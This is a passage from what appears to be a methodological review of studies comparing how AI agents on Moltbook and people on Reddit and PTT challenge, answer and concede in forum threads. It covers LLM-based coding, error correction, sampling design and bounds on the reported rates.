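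Correction brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the human result. But with human labels for only 10% of the tweets in the analysis, the corrected confidence interval was 0.30 wide with the best model and 0.46 with the worst, compared with 0.25 for human labels alone. Combining three open models only matched the human labels. A weight like *λ* should have prevented this loss of precision by giving a poor coder less influence. In the other two datasets, most uncorrected estimates were closer to the human ones, though some models overstated the effect.

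Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show why we can't use validation scores to pick a model whose estimates need no correction. They used eight models to rescore children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The estimated effect was 0.44 with the human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

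These studies all treat human labels as the truth. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single right label, and they propose reporting a range instead, from the rate if no ambiguous message contains the act to the rate if all of them do. If 11% of people's replies are clear challenges and 3% are ambiguous, their rate is between 11% and 14%. If 8% of agents' replies are clear challenges and 7% are ambiguous, their rate is between 8% and 15%. The ranges overlap, so we can't say which group challenges more. Researchers can avoid having people review every message by estimating ambiguity from disagreement between several LLMs and correcting that estimate with a random sample, much as in prediction-powered inference.

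### Choosing and coding the sample

Researchers comparing agents and people need a separate random sample from each forum, large enough to estimate the coder's errors there. A pooled sample, like the 265 items used to check the cue lists on Moltbook and Reddit, can give a single recall figure that is wrong for both. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that coding the most recent, easiest or most ambiguous documents instead of a random sample invalidates the correction.

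The sample has to include messages that the automated coder rejected, because any examples it missed are among them. A small random sample may contain no examples of a rare act. If 2% of messages contain the act, 13% of random samples of 100 messages will include none. Since we don't know the true labels in advance, we can sample by the automated coder's labels instead, as long as we record each message's probability of being selected.

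On the invented agent forum, the LLM flagged 800 replies and rejected 9,200. Suppose people code 100 of the flagged replies and 300 of the rejected ones. Each flagged reply in the sample then represents 8 replies, and each rejected one about 30.7. If people find 78 challenges among the flagged replies and 20 among the rejected ones, the estimated total is 78 × 8 + 20 × 30.7, or about 1,240 challenges (12.4%), with a margin of ±2.7 points. Coding 200 of each would widen the margin to ±3.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the large rejected group. A study of what happens after a challenge needs to code more of the flagged replies, since its results depend on the precision of the LLM's flags.

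Coders who know that an agent wrote a message may dismiss "fair point" as automatic politeness. They should get messages from both forums in random order, without usernames, platform names or the LLM's label. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check code for security flaws, similarly hid the experimental condition and whether each answer was correct. Writing style may still reveal which messages came from agents, so researchers could ask the coders afterwards to guess each message's source. Hiding the platform is impossible when one forum is in Mandarin and the other in English, as in the gossip study by Hua and colleagues.

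Before looking at the results, researchers should fix the codebook, model, prompt, sample sizes, correction method and a rule for messages on which the human coders disagree. Messages used to improve the prompt or codebook shouldn't be in the sample used for correction, because the automatic coder will probably do better on them than on new ones. *Trusting the Tool* fixed its models, measures and main test before running seven further models, but made the plan public only after collecting the data. Publishing the plan first would let outsiders check that the researchers hadn't tried several combinations and kept the one they liked.

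## Challenge and repair on Moltbook and Reddit

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a forum of AI agents can correct its members in public, as forums of people often do. They reasoned that this requires comments that answer other comments, replies to the challenges among them, and challenged authors who return to clarify, concede or defend what they wrote. Moltbook scored far below Reddit on all three. The study lacks the large, human-coded random samples from each forum needed to adjust fully for coding errors, but it reports enough detail to estimate how much of the gap those errors could explain.

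### Five pairs of communities

The Moltbook data cover the site's first three weeks, from 28 January to 17 February 2026. Zhang and colleagues looked for communities with enough nested comments to study and a plausible counterpart on Reddit. They excluded any community where five accounts wrote more than half of the nested comments, because its rates would reflect those accounts more than the community. This ruled out Moltbook's technology community, where five accounts wrote 78.5% of the nested comments and one agent wrote 35.6%. In the communities they kept, the top five accounts wrote at most 41.6%. The top five's share was lower in the Reddit communities, even in their first six months (2% to 26%), so a few unusual accounts can still sway the Moltbook rates more easily.

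Five pairs of communities remained. The philosophy and "today I learned" communities have the same names on both sites. In the other three pairs, Moltbook's "ponderings" is paired with r/Showerthoughts, "builds" with r/buildapc, and "ai" with r/science, which is the loosest match. The average gap in how often challenged authors return changes by less than three percentage points when any one pair is left out.

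For Reddit, the study uses comments from 2018 to 2021 but loads at most 3 million per community, in roughly chronological order. This cap cut off the later years for every community except r/philosophy, and the data for r/Showerthoughts and r/todayilearned come from 2018 alone. Repeating the analysis on a random third of the posts changed the rates by at most 0.2 points, but those posts come from the same years, so this doesn't test whether people behaved differently later.

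By design, the paper reports no p-values for the comparison between platforms. With five pairs there are only 32 ways to assign the platform labels, so a permutation test couldn't produce a p-value below 0.031. Episodes from the same thread or author aren't independent, so the far smaller p-values from a test that treated them as independent wouldn't be valid. The evidence for a difference between platforms is the size of the gap and its presence in all five pairs.

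### From challenge to repair

The challenge cues detected 724,664 episodes on Reddit and 1,005 on Moltbook (1,006 in some of the paper's tables). The table shows averages across the five communities on each platform for the share of nested comments and for what happened in the replies below the challenges.

| | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
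| Challenges that get a reply from anybody (follow-up) | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges where someone answers a reply to the challenge | 38.5% | 0.09% |
| Challenges with a repair cue anywhere in the replies below | 12.6% | 0.35% |
| Challenges with a detected direct repair | 2.6% | 0.0% |

Challenged authors returned more often in every Reddit community than in any Moltbook community, in 32% to 51% of episodes compared with 0.9% to 1.6%. Longer response windows raise Reddit's repair rate, but Moltbook's stays near zero.

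Because Moltbook was newer than Reddit, Zhang and colleagues also extracted the first six months of each Reddit community. In those months, 56.3% of comments were nested and challenged authors returned 39.6% of the time. Direct repair was slightly more common than in the main sample, at 2.9%. Reddit's age therefore explains little of the difference between the platforms.

### Two versions of follow-up

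Some of these rates are inconsistent. As Zhang and colleagues note, the return rate can't be higher than the follow-up rate, because if a challenged author returns, somebody has replied. Yet Moltbook's philosophy community has a return rate of 1.6% and a follow-up rate of 1.2%, and its ai community has a return rate of 1.1% and a follow-up rate of 0.0%.

This is probably because the two rates come from different sets of episodes. The five Moltbook follow-up rates exactly match 2, 8, 4, 0 and 1 replies among the 769 episodes in the test of response windows. The return rates don't fit those episode counts and probably come from the full 1,005 episodes.

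The definition of a follow-up seems to change within the Reddit results. The headline follow-up rate is 58.8%, but the test of the strict cue list gives 40.3% for the same 724,664 episodes. In that test, the follow-up rate is always slightly below the rate of author return (40.3% against 40.9% with the full list). It could not be lower if any reply counted as a follow-up, but this is what we would expect if only a direct reply from the challenged author counted.

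The six-month check shows the same pattern, with a follow-up rate of 38.8% and a return rate of 39.6%. The paper compares that follow-up rate with the headline 58.8% and concludes that follow-up was 20 points lower in Reddit's early months. If the 38.8% includes only replies by the challenged author, it should be compared with 40.3%, and the early rate was only 1.5 points lower.

The overall result holds because Moltbook's rate is below 2% under either definition. But the definition matters when comparing the Reddit figure with a rate from another study, since 59% and 40% apparently measure different things.

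### What the challenge cues caught

The larger worry is that many of the detected challenges may not be real ones. An LLM coder checked 50 from each platform and confirmed 66% on Reddit but only 22% on Moltbook, so nearly four in five Moltbook episodes may begin with a comment that isn't a challenge.

The example that Zhang and colleagues print to illustrate a challenge met with silence may not be a challenge. An agent in the philosophy community praises another writer's "profound insight" that values can't be reduced and must anchor intelligence. A second agent replies that "it implies three things" for ethical AI, beginning with "Stop trying to compress values into clean rules." The reply contains two challenge cues, "stop" and the "rule" in "rules". But it is advising people who build AI, and its advice follows from the view that the first agent had just endorsed. As printed, the reply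 doesn't contest the first comment's truth, evidence, meaning or appropriateness, so it doesn't meet the study's definition of a challenge. (Both comments are shortened, and the missing text could contain an objection.) The first agent had nothing to repair, and many people wouldn't have replied either.

The Reddit example is a better fit, since it shows a partial concession to a mild challenge. Someone asks why we have a drive to find meaning in life, and another person answers that this is like asking why we need to breathe. The first writer replies "Yeah I guess you're right" and then explains why the question still seems interesting.

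The difference in precision also affects how contentious the two forums look. The cues flagged 11% of nested comments in Moltbook's philosophy community and about 13% in r/philosophy, so a reader could easily get the impression that agents challenge as often as people, though Zhang and colleagues don't claim this. If the precision figures hold for these two communities, real challenges caught by the cues make up about 2.5% of nested comments on Moltbook and 8% on Reddit.

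### Bounds on the follow-up rates

Zhang and colleagues divide the rates of author return by precision, which raises them to 62% on Reddit (40.9 / 0.66) and 5.5% on Moltbook (1.2 / 0.22). This correction narrows the relative gap, from people returning 34 times as often as agents to 11 times as often, but it widens the difference in percentage points.

These corrected rates are upper bounds. The lower bound assumes that the author returned after every false challenge. Of every 100 detected challenges on Reddit, 34 are false, and the author returned after 41. If 34 of those returns followed false challenges, only 7 followed the 66 real ones, a rate of about 10%.

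The table shows the ranges this calculation gives for the other rates. The ranges were calculated for this reference and do not appear in the paper. They are based on the assumptions that the LLM coder's confirmations are correct and that precision is the same in all five communities on a platform.

| | Reddit, published | Reddit, possible range | Moltbook, published | Moltbook, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
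| Anybody replies | 58.8% | 38–89% | 1.8% | 0–8% |
| Challenged author returns | 40.9% | 10–62% | 1.2% | 0–5% |
| Someone answers a reply to the challenge | 38.5% | 7–58% | 0.09% | 0–0.4% |
| Detected direct repair | 2.6% | 0–4% | 0.0% | 0% |

On every measure except direct repair, the lowest possible Reddit rate is above the highest possible Moltbook rate. For author return, however, the two ranges would overlap if the LLM coder had confirmed 31 of the 50 Reddit challenges instead of 33. The follow-up result is more robust. With samples of only 50, precision could be as low as 52% on Reddit and 13% on Moltbook, but even then at least 21% of real challenges on Reddit got a reply, compared with at most 14% on Moltbook.

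The possible range for Reddit's direct repair rate includes zero. Moltbook's rate of zero comes from only about 220 real challenges and, by the rule of three, is compatible with a detected repair rate of up to 1.4%.

These are worst cases, and the true rates are probably much closer to the published ones. The Reddit rate for author return would be at the bottom of its range only if authors came back after every false challenge and almost no real ones. But they returned after about 37% of ordinary replies in the same threads. If false challenges are like those replies, the return rate after real challenges is about 47%. On Moltbook, authors returned after less than 2% of ordinary replies, so the rate for real challenges is more likely to be 1% or 2% than 5%.

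### Repairs under other coders

The repair cues miss about half of repairs (recall is 0.48), so Zhang and colleagues raise their estimate of Moltbook's repair rate from at most 0.5%, in the longest response windows, to about 1%.

In the same human check, the cues' precision was 0.91. That is probably too high for ordinary comments, because the test sample deliberately included many likely repairs. If half the sampled items were repairs, the cues' specificity would be about 95%. On a forum where 5% of replies are repairs, their precision would then fall to roughly 35%, and most of the replies they flagged would be false alarms, such as polite thanks.

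The gap remains when LLM coders replace the repair cues. Substantive repair was about 20 times as common on Reddit as on Moltbook by GPT-5.4's labels (47.4% against 2.4%) and about 15 times as common by Claude Sonnet 4.6's (22.2% against 1.5%). This is good evidence that the gap doesn't depend on the list of repair cues. The episodes were still found with the challenge cues, so the bounds apply here too. With GPT-5.4's labels, the repair rate after real challenges is at least 20% on Reddit and at most 11% on Moltbook. With Claude's, the ranges overlap (0% to 34% on Reddit and 0% to 7% on Moltbook), but the Reddit rate could be as low as Moltbook's only if most of the repairs on Reddit followed false challenges.

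The LLM coders' repair counts are also hard to reconcile with how often challenged authors returned. GPT-5.4 found a repair in 47.4% of the Reddit episodes it read, but challenged authors returned in only 40.9% of all Reddit episodes. On Moltbook, GPT-5.4 found 24 repairs and Claude found 15, but authors returned in only about 12 of the 1,005 episodes (1.2%). The coders may have counted repairs by other participants, or read comments outside the reply chain that the return rate covers. They also used the study's widest definition of repair, which GPT-5.4 seems to have applied to almost any real answer. Its 47.4% is therefore closer to measuring how often someone responds than how often someone backs down or clarifies.

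Because the second annotator's labels were excluded, the human check on Moltbook uses only one person's labels for 55 episodes. We therefore don't know how well two people would agree on what counts as a repair by an agent.

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents can repair but don't come back to do it. Their evidence includes a sample of 100 Moltbook episodes in which only nine threads continued after the challenge. The challenged author came back in eight of them, often with what the coders considered a substantive repair. Nine threads are enough to show that such repairs happen, but a percentage based on them would have a margin of error of up to 33 points.

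The eight returns in this sample conflict with a figure elsewhere in the paper. The sample of 100 came from the 231 Moltbook challenges that the strict cue list detected, and the paper puts the return rate for all 231 at 1.5%, or three or four authors. The two tables must define a return differently or use differently reconstructed threads.

### Challenges and ordinary replies

People on Reddit might return to a thread because someone challenged them or because they return to most threads. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues paired each challenge with a reply from the same thread that contained no challenge cue and was within one level of the challenge's depth. They found matches for about 552,000 challenges.

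| | After a challenge | After an ordinary reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author returns | 43.5% | 37.4% | 6.1 points |
| Someone answers a reply | 38.5% | 32.0% | 6.5 points |

Repair cues were also 2.9 points more common after a challenge. All these differences are statistically significant and appear in all five communities, though the difference in author return ranges from 2.3 points on r/buildapc to 8.6 on r/science. People on r/buildapc, a forum for building computers, presumably come back for advice whether or not anyone challenges them.

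Coding errors probably make the effect of a challenge look smaller than it is. If a third of the detected challenges are ordinary replies, the difference in author return for real challenges would be about 9 points instead of 6. The cues will also have missed some challenges, which were then counted as ordinary replies.

Zhang and colleagues take this comparison as support for the view that Reddit's higher rates are a response to challenge. It does show that challenges have an effect of their own, since Reddit authors returned 43.5% of the time after a challenge and 37.4% of the time when nobody had visibly objected. But most of the returns after a challenge would have happened without one. On Moltbook, authors returned less than 2% of the time after either kind of reply. Most of the gap between the platforms therefore comes from how often people and agents answer replies of any kind, and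 only a small part from how they react to being challenged.

Moltbook challenges may be less likely to get an answer than comments in general. Eziz found that 9.6% of comments in the site's first week got a direct reply, while only 1.8% of detected challenges got a follow-up. Depth is a likely reason, since most comments sit directly under a post, where an agent reading the post may see them, and every detected challenge is at least one level further down.

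Zhang and colleagues also tested whether authors write differently after being challenged. On Reddit, challenged authors went on to write longer comments, with slightly more hedging and more challenge cues, than similar authors who hadn't been challenged. The researchers then repeated the test with a sham event, placed a quarter of the way through the comments each author wrote before the real challenge. On average, the shifts after the sham event were 1.7 to 2.6 times as large as those after the real one. People who attract challenges were evidently changing their style already, so these shifts aren't evidence that being challenged taught them anything. The same test on 234 challenged Moltbook authors showed no significant change.

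### Showing agents the challenge

Agents can't answer challenges they don't see, so Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment outside Moltbook. They gave a language model a claim it had supposedly posted and asked for its next reply in the thread. In half the conditions the prompt included the text of a challenge, and in the other half it included only a short notice. They also varied whether the agent received a targeted notification and whether the exchange had several turns. Four models wrote 12,000 replies each, across five topics and ten personas, and the program counted the replies that contained a repair cue.

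The table shows the share of such replies, with a range because each model ran at three temperatures.

| | Challenge visible | Challenge hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40–42% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43–54% | 10–12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64–69% | 28–34% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 49–55% | 37–48% |

Seeing the challenge raised the rate for every model. Notification raised it by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and over 25 for Qwen but lowered it slightly for Llama.

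Prompt length does not explain why replies contain a repair cue more often when the challenge is visible. A visible challenge is about 500 characters long, while the notice that replaces a hidden one is about 10. To test whether this difference mattered, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 friendly comments on the same topics, as long as the challenges but without any objection. Its replies contained a repair cue 7.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% when the challenge was hidden and 40.9% when it was visible.

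It also makes the result less surprising, since a friendly comment, unlike a challenge, gives a model nothing to concede. The experiment shows that models write phrases like "fair point" in response to an objection. It doesn't show whether they then change the claim, and the study of apologies by Alnasser and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they do.

In the last row of the table, the challenge was hidden from gpt-oss-20B, so it had no objection to concede to, yet up to 48% of its replies contained a repair cue. If agents like this one returned to their Moltbook threads as often as people do on Reddit, the repair rate measured with the cue list might be very high but mostly spurious.

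Zhang and colleagues point out that in the least favourable condition, with the challenge hidden, no notification and a single turn, GPT-5.4's rate fell to between 2% and 3%, close to the zero they found on Moltbook. But every model in the experiment had to reply, so the experiment measures how often a reply contains a repair cue, while the Moltbook rate measures how often a challenge leads to such a reply. The challenged author came back in only about 1% of Moltbook episodes, so the rate there would be near zero however conciliatory the agents were. The similarity between the two rates is therefore weak evidence that they have the same cause.

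### Coding, platform and agents

The silence on Moltbook also shows up in measures that involve no coding of challenges, so coding errors can't explain it. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), only 6.5% of comments received a reply, and no thread went more than five levels deep. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 8.6% of Moltbook's post authors ever commented in their own threads, and they cite roughly 30% to 40% for Reddit.

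Incomplete data collection is a more plausible explanation for Moltbook's low rates. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook's programming interface doesn't support paging through deep comment threads, so an ordinary crawl misses some nested comments. A reply to a nested challenge is at least three levels down and would be among the easiest to miss, which would make an answered challenge look unanswered. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 7,243 heavily discussed posts again at full depth, and their combined data still show few exchanges. Missing comments may therefore have lowered Moltbook's rates somewhat, but they are unlikely to have produced a thirtyfold difference.

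Platform design probably accounts for much of the rest. In an early version of Moltbook's instruction file for agents, the suggested routine for checking in was to fetch new posts. The file lists no command for finding replies to one's own comments. To discover a challenge, an agent would have to remember where it had commented, fetch that post's comments and look through them. When answering, it would also have to fill in the parent field, or the study's program wouldn't connect its answer to the challenge. The file encourages agents to "reply to replies", but general encouragement of this kind had little effect on Moltbook until it became a step in the checklist.

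This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it on the site itself. A direct test would randomly select half the agents, add replies to their comments to their routines, and compare how often each half returned.

We still know almost nothing about how readily the agents concede. On Reddit, challenged authors made about 6 detected direct repairs for every 100 times they returned (2.6 / 40.9). If the roughly 12 Moltbook authors who returned had been just as likely to make a detectable repair, there would still have been a 45% chance of finding none. The zero in the headline table is therefore no evidence that agents who return after a challenge are more stubborn than people who do. At Moltbook's rate of return, observing even 200 returning authors would take about 17,000 detected challenges.

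## Challenge and agreement on Moltbook and PTT

Agents can dispute what another agent wrote even if that agent never replies. Hua and colleagues measured how often disputes occur in threads that open with gossip, meaning a judgment about someone absent from the conversation. Their coder labeled at least one reply as disputing the opening judgment in 65.1% of threads on PTT, the Taiwanese bulletin board, and in 21.3% on Moltbook. But two people who checked a small sample rejected most of the challenge labels from PTT, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how we correct for the coder's errors.

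### Forums and threads

Hua and colleagues chose PTT over Reddit because Moltbook copies Reddit's design. They wanted a public forum because people do much of their gossiping in private, and a difference between Moltbook and private messages could have come from the setting instead of the speakers.

The threads come from posts that Claude Sonnet 5 classified as gossip, 1,015 on PTT and 153 on Moltbook. About half of the PTT posts came from a random sample of six busy boards, and the rest from an extra sample of Boy-Girl, a board about relationships. Random sampling found little gossip on Moltbook, so most of the Moltbook posts came from searches for evaluative words and terms like "receipts". Posts found this way may be blunter or better documented than ordinary gossip, which could affect how many replies dispute them. Hua and colleagues compared random and keyword posts when analyzing the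 evidence given for gossip, but not when analyzing challenges.

The study covered all 103 Moltbook threads with at least one retrievable comment and a random sample of 175 PTT threads with at least three comments, coding no more than 15 replies per thread. The coder then excluded 18 Moltbook threads and 6 PTT threads because their opening posts turned out not to judge an absent person. That left 169 PTT threads and 85 Moltbook threads, though only 61 of the Moltbook threads had a usable reply.

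### What the coder found

Claude Opus 4.8 coded each thread in one request. It first summarized the opening judgment in one sentence. It then labelled each reply as off-topic or, by its net effect on the thread's consensus, as aligning, challenging, neutral or soliciting more gossip. It gave a reason of at most ten words for each label and flagged cases it couldn't decide.

In one Moltbook thread, an agent dismisses another agent's fluent self-justifications as "evidence of accommodation". Others join in, saying for instance that fluency signals "stagnation, not growth". The coder labelled 14 replies as aligning and one as neutral on the first run, then ten as aligning and five as neutral on a second run with the same text. Neither run labelled any reply as a challenge, so the thread-level result was the same both times.

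The table leaves out off-topic replies and anything the original poster wrote later in the thread.

| | PTT | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with a usable reply | 169 | 61 |
| On-topic replies | 2,106 | 239 |
| Replies that align | 50.1% | 67.4% |
| Replies that challenge | 26.2% | 10.0% |
| Replies that add something neutral | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Replies that solicit more gossip | 0.9% | 0.4% |
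| Threads whose first reply challenges | 26.0% | 6.6% |
| Threads with at least one challenge | 65.1% | 21.3% |
| Threads with no challenge after the first aligning reply | 44.7% | 83.6% |

On both forums, the first reply usually agrees. On PTT somebody then tends to object, while on Moltbook the agreement mostly lasts, which Hua and colleagues call consensus locking. The Moltbook figures rest on only 24 challenges in 13 threads, compared with about 550 in 110 threads on PTT.

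Hua and colleagues also checked whether a few busy accounts or threads had produced the gap. The 239 Moltbook replies came from 140 accounts, and the busiest account wrote 15. The gap in the share of replies that challenge remained significant (*p* = 0.001) with standard errors that allow for correlation between replies in the same thread or by the same account. This calculation treats the coder's labels as correct.

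### Thread length

The figure for lasting agreement exaggerates the difference between Moltbook and PTT because it includes threads that ended after one aligning reply. Eighteen of the 61 Moltbook threads had only one usable reply. Among threads with at least three usable replies, agreement lasted in 72.7% on Moltbook and 43.9% on PTT, a gap of 29 percentage points instead of 39.

Hua and colleagues also cut every thread to the same number of on-topic replies and counted the threads that still contained a challenge.

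| Replies kept | PTT | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 26.0% | 6.6% |
| First 2 | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| First 3 | 40.2% | 14.8% |
| First 5 | 49.1% | 19.7% |
| All coded | 65.1% | 21.3% |

The gap is there from the first reply, so thread length can't be the main cause. The challenge rate at each position is less certain because the counts are small. On Moltbook, the first, second and third replies include four, three and three challenges, and the rate jumps to 18.5% at the fourth reply, where five of 27 replies are challenges.

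These controls also depend on the coder, because a reply that it wrongly discards as off-topic loses its place in the sequence.

### The off-topic filter

The coder discarded 224 of 463 Moltbook replies (48.4%) and 104 of 2,210 PTT replies (4.7%). Moltbook plausibly contains that much irrelevant material. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) used a language model to classify 2,000 comments from the site. It labeled 28% as spam and 22% as off-topic, though they did not sample comments in proportion to how common each kind was. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that 51.2% of Moltbook comments were exact duplicates of templates.

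If the discarded replies contain no challenges, leaving them out narrows the gap between Moltbook and PTT. With the discarded replies in the denominator, challenges would make up 5.2% of Moltbook replies and about 25% of PTT replies, a ratio of 4.8 instead of 2.6. But if the coder discarded real challenges, the Moltbook rate is too low.

To test the filter, two annotators independently judged 20 replies from each forum, half of which the coder had discarded. They agreed with each other on 39 of the 40 replies, but one agreed with the coder on only 27 and the other on only 28. Hua and colleagues write that in nearly all the cases where the annotators disagreed with the coder, it had wrongly discarded a Moltbook reply. Their agreement figures don't fit this, since the coder differed from the annotators on five of the 20 Moltbook replies and on seven or eight of the 20 PTT replies, depending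 on the annotator.

Still, mistakes in the filter matter more on Moltbook, where the coder discarded almost as many replies as it kept. Of the 224 discarded replies, 65 needed no judgment because they were deleted, empty or token-minting posts. The human check included nine of the other 159, and annotators each found between zero and two challenges among the nine. Each of the nine represents about 18 replies, so two challenges would mean the coder missed roughly 35, more than the 24 it found.

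### The human check on challenges

The 40 replies used to test the filter were half of a sample of 80. In the other half, the coder had labeled ten replies from each forum as aligning and ten as challenges. The annotators confirmed 70% and 73% of the coder's challenge labels on Moltbook, but only 25% and 42% on PTT.

If we multiply each forum's challenge rate by the share of labels that the annotators confirmed, the rate falls from 26.2% to about 7% or 11% on PTT, and from 10.0% to about 7% on Moltbook. This removes most of the gap between the forums in challenges per reply, but it ignores any challenges the coder missed.

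On PTT, one annotator had a kappa of 0.64 with the coder for telling alignment from challenge. That is compatible with these low confirmation rates because the kappa covers only replies that both of them labelled as either alignment or challenge. It excludes replies that the coder called a challenge and the annotator called neutral.

The PTT percentages are very uncertain because they represent three and five of 12 labels, from six threads. Even if we treat the 12 as independent, five confirmations are compatible with a true rate between 15% and 72%. The annotators also often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.55 for distinguishing alignment from challenge across both forums. Hua and colleagues therefore describe the per-reply rates as unconfirmed instead of treating the annotators' labels as the truth.

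### Recalibrating the results

Hua and colleagues used the human labels to estimate what the two rates would be without the coder's errors:

1. For each forum and each label in the sample, they calculated how often the annotators called the reply a challenge and how often they called it off-topic.
2. They applied these rates to all 2,673 coded replies, except the 65 that needed no judgment.
3. The stance sample included no replies that the coder had labelled neutral or soliciting. They handled these in two ways, assuming either that the coder had made no mistakes or that its mistakes were like those on aligning replies.
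4. They repeated the calculation 4,000 times, drawing the sampled threads anew each time, to obtain 95% intervals.

They recalibrated with four versions of the human labels, such as one annotator's labels or only the challenges both annotators identified. Using each version with each of the two assumptions in step 3 gives eight recalibrations. The table shows the ratio of PTT's challenge rate to Moltbook's for three of them.

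| Labels used | Ratio per reply | Ratio per thread |
|---|---|---|
| Coder, uncorrected | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Annotator A | 2.1 (0.4 to 5.9) | 3.6 (1.1 to 8.0) |
| Annotator B | 1.0 (0.3 to 2.4) | 1.6 (0.8 to 2.9) |
| Both annotators | 1.6 (0.2 to 5.5) | 2.8 (0.8 to 7.8) |

Across all eight, the per-reply ratio ranges from 1.0 to 2.4, and every interval includes 1 (no difference). The thread-level ratio ranges from 1.5 to 3.6. Hua and colleagues conclude that the thread-level gap holds in all eight and base their main claim on it.

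Every estimate is above 1, so the result holds in that sense. But several of the thread-level intervals also include 1, and the lowest reaches 0.7. Hua and colleagues treat intervals that include 1 as a reason not to rely on the per-reply ratio, and the same standard should apply to threads. The eight recalibrations all use the same 80 replies, so they don't confirm the result independently. The evidence favours more disputed threads on PTT, but after correction it is compatible with anything from no difference to an eightfold one.

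The thread-level figure should be more reliable, because a thread stops counting as disputed only if every challenge label in it is wrong. Of PTT's 110 disputed threads, 66 have three or more such labels, as do 3 of Moltbook's 13. If each label has a 42% chance of being right and errors are independent, a thread with three labels has an 80% chance of containing a real challenge.

However, the errors seem to cluster. Nine of the 12 PTT labels were disputed, and those nine came from only four threads. Hua and colleagues argue that clustering makes their recalibration conservative, because the errors then affect fewer threads. I think clustering has the opposite effect for false challenges.

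If the three labels in a thread are all right or all wrong together, the chance that the thread contains a real challenge is 42% instead of 80%. In the extreme case, where this holds for every thread, PTT's share of disputed threads falls from 65% to between 16% and 27%, and Moltbook's falls from 21% to about 15%. Missed challenges may also cluster, which could raise the ratio again, so the net effect is unclear.

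More human labels would settle much of this. People could code all 398 Moltbook replies that need judgment, and labeling a few hundred PTT replies from many threads would give a far better estimate of the coder's errors there.

### PTT's approval tags

PTT offers some independent evidence, because people tag their comments as a "push" (approval), a "boo" (disapproval) or a neutral arrow. The coder could see these tags, although Hua and colleagues instructed it to ignore them. To check whether it had, they removed the tags and coded everything again, leaving the Moltbook text unchanged to measure how much the labels vary between runs.

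Kappa between the two runs was 0.81 on PTT and 0.86 on Moltbook for all five labels, and 0.94 on PTT for alignment against challenge. PTT's challenge rate rose slightly without the tags, from 26.2% to 28.9%, so the coder hadn't simply copied the tags.

Without seeing the tags, the coder labelled 52.0% of booed comments and 21.1% of pushed comments as challenges, so its labels pick up some real disagreement. But we can't calculate its error rate from the tags, because the tags measure something slightly different. Chuang and Hsieh explain in *Stance Classification on PTT Comments* that a tag can express an attitude to the topic, the poster or an earlier commenter. Someone who boos a commenter for defending the target is taking the poster's side, which counts as alignment under net push.

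The tags and the coder give different pictures of the Boy-Girl board, which supplied half of the PTT threads. In Chuang and Hsieh's data, boos made up 24% of pushes and boos on the Gossiping board but only 5% on Boy-Girl. Yet Hua and colleagues' coder found similar challenge rates on every board, from 20.3% to 28.6%. People on Boy-Girl may object without booing. Or the coder may overcount challenges there, in which case the human check may understate the coder's precision on PTT as a whole, since 75% of the checked challenge labels came from Boy-Girl. Hua and colleagues dismiss this second explanation because the coder's challenge rates are similar across boards, but its precision could still differ between them.

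### Other differences between the forums

Language and comment length both differ between the forums. PTT limits a comment line to 27 Chinese characters according to Chuang and Hsieh, or 45 according to *Detecting Inactive Cyberwarriors from Online Forums* (Wang and Chen, 2023). In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with default settings on Moltbook, and its posts and comments averaged 92 words. An agent writing at that length can agree with most of a judgment and dispute one part, but net push would record only the agreement. A short PTT comment gives the coder less to weigh, but also fewer clues to sarcasm.

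Chuang and Hsieh also note that PTT splits long comments into several lines. Hua and colleagues don't say whether they rejoined the lines. If they didn't, one long objection could count as several challenges, which would affect the per-reply rate more than the thread-level rate.

PTT is also much older than Moltbook, and people may challenge a judgment more readily once they know a community and its members' reputations. Hua and colleagues tested this and found that PTT's challenge rate hardly changed between 2013 (26.9%) and 2023 (25.8%). This is good evidence against a trend over the decade, but PTT was already 18 years old in 2013, so it doesn't show how people behave on a new forum.

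The effect of topic is harder to separate from that of the speakers. Boy-Girl threads are mostly about partners and exes, while Moltbook's agents mostly judge other agents. The high PTT rate doesn't depend on relationship talk, because challenges were more common in threads from the other boards (67.8%) than in those from Boy-Girl (58.0%). But no PTT board covers the kind of topic that agents discuss on Moltbook. Gossip about peers also relies on quotations and documents much more often on Moltbook than on PTT (36.8% against 8.7%), and readers may have less to dispute when the evidence is in the post.

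The coder may also belong to the same model family as some of the agents. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it judges. Researchers can't do that on Moltbook, because only 8 of the 230 account descriptions that Hua and colleagues could check named a model.

Finally, the Moltbook rate depends on which accounts happened to reply. Wilson and colleagues gave agents different personalities and counted phrases such as "I disagree" and "but". A contrarian agent used 33 per hundred sentences, the default agent 11 and an agreeable one 8, all with the same underlying model. Some accounts may not be autonomous, since *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that people were behind most of the site's viral stories about agents. A different mix of personalities and human involvement could change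 Moltbook's challenge rate even if the models stayed the same.

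## Why other studies of agents report different rates

Studies of Moltbook differ widely on how often agents object. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran a trained classifier over the site's comments and found conflict in 0.01% of the relations between messages. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints in 34% of a set of posts about token trading. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) sorts comments by keyword and concludes that agents selectively caution one another about risky instructions. All three cover the site's first six weeks, so changes in behaviour over time can't explain much of the difference.

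The table compares these instruments with those from the Reddit and PTT comparisons. All the rates are for Moltbook.

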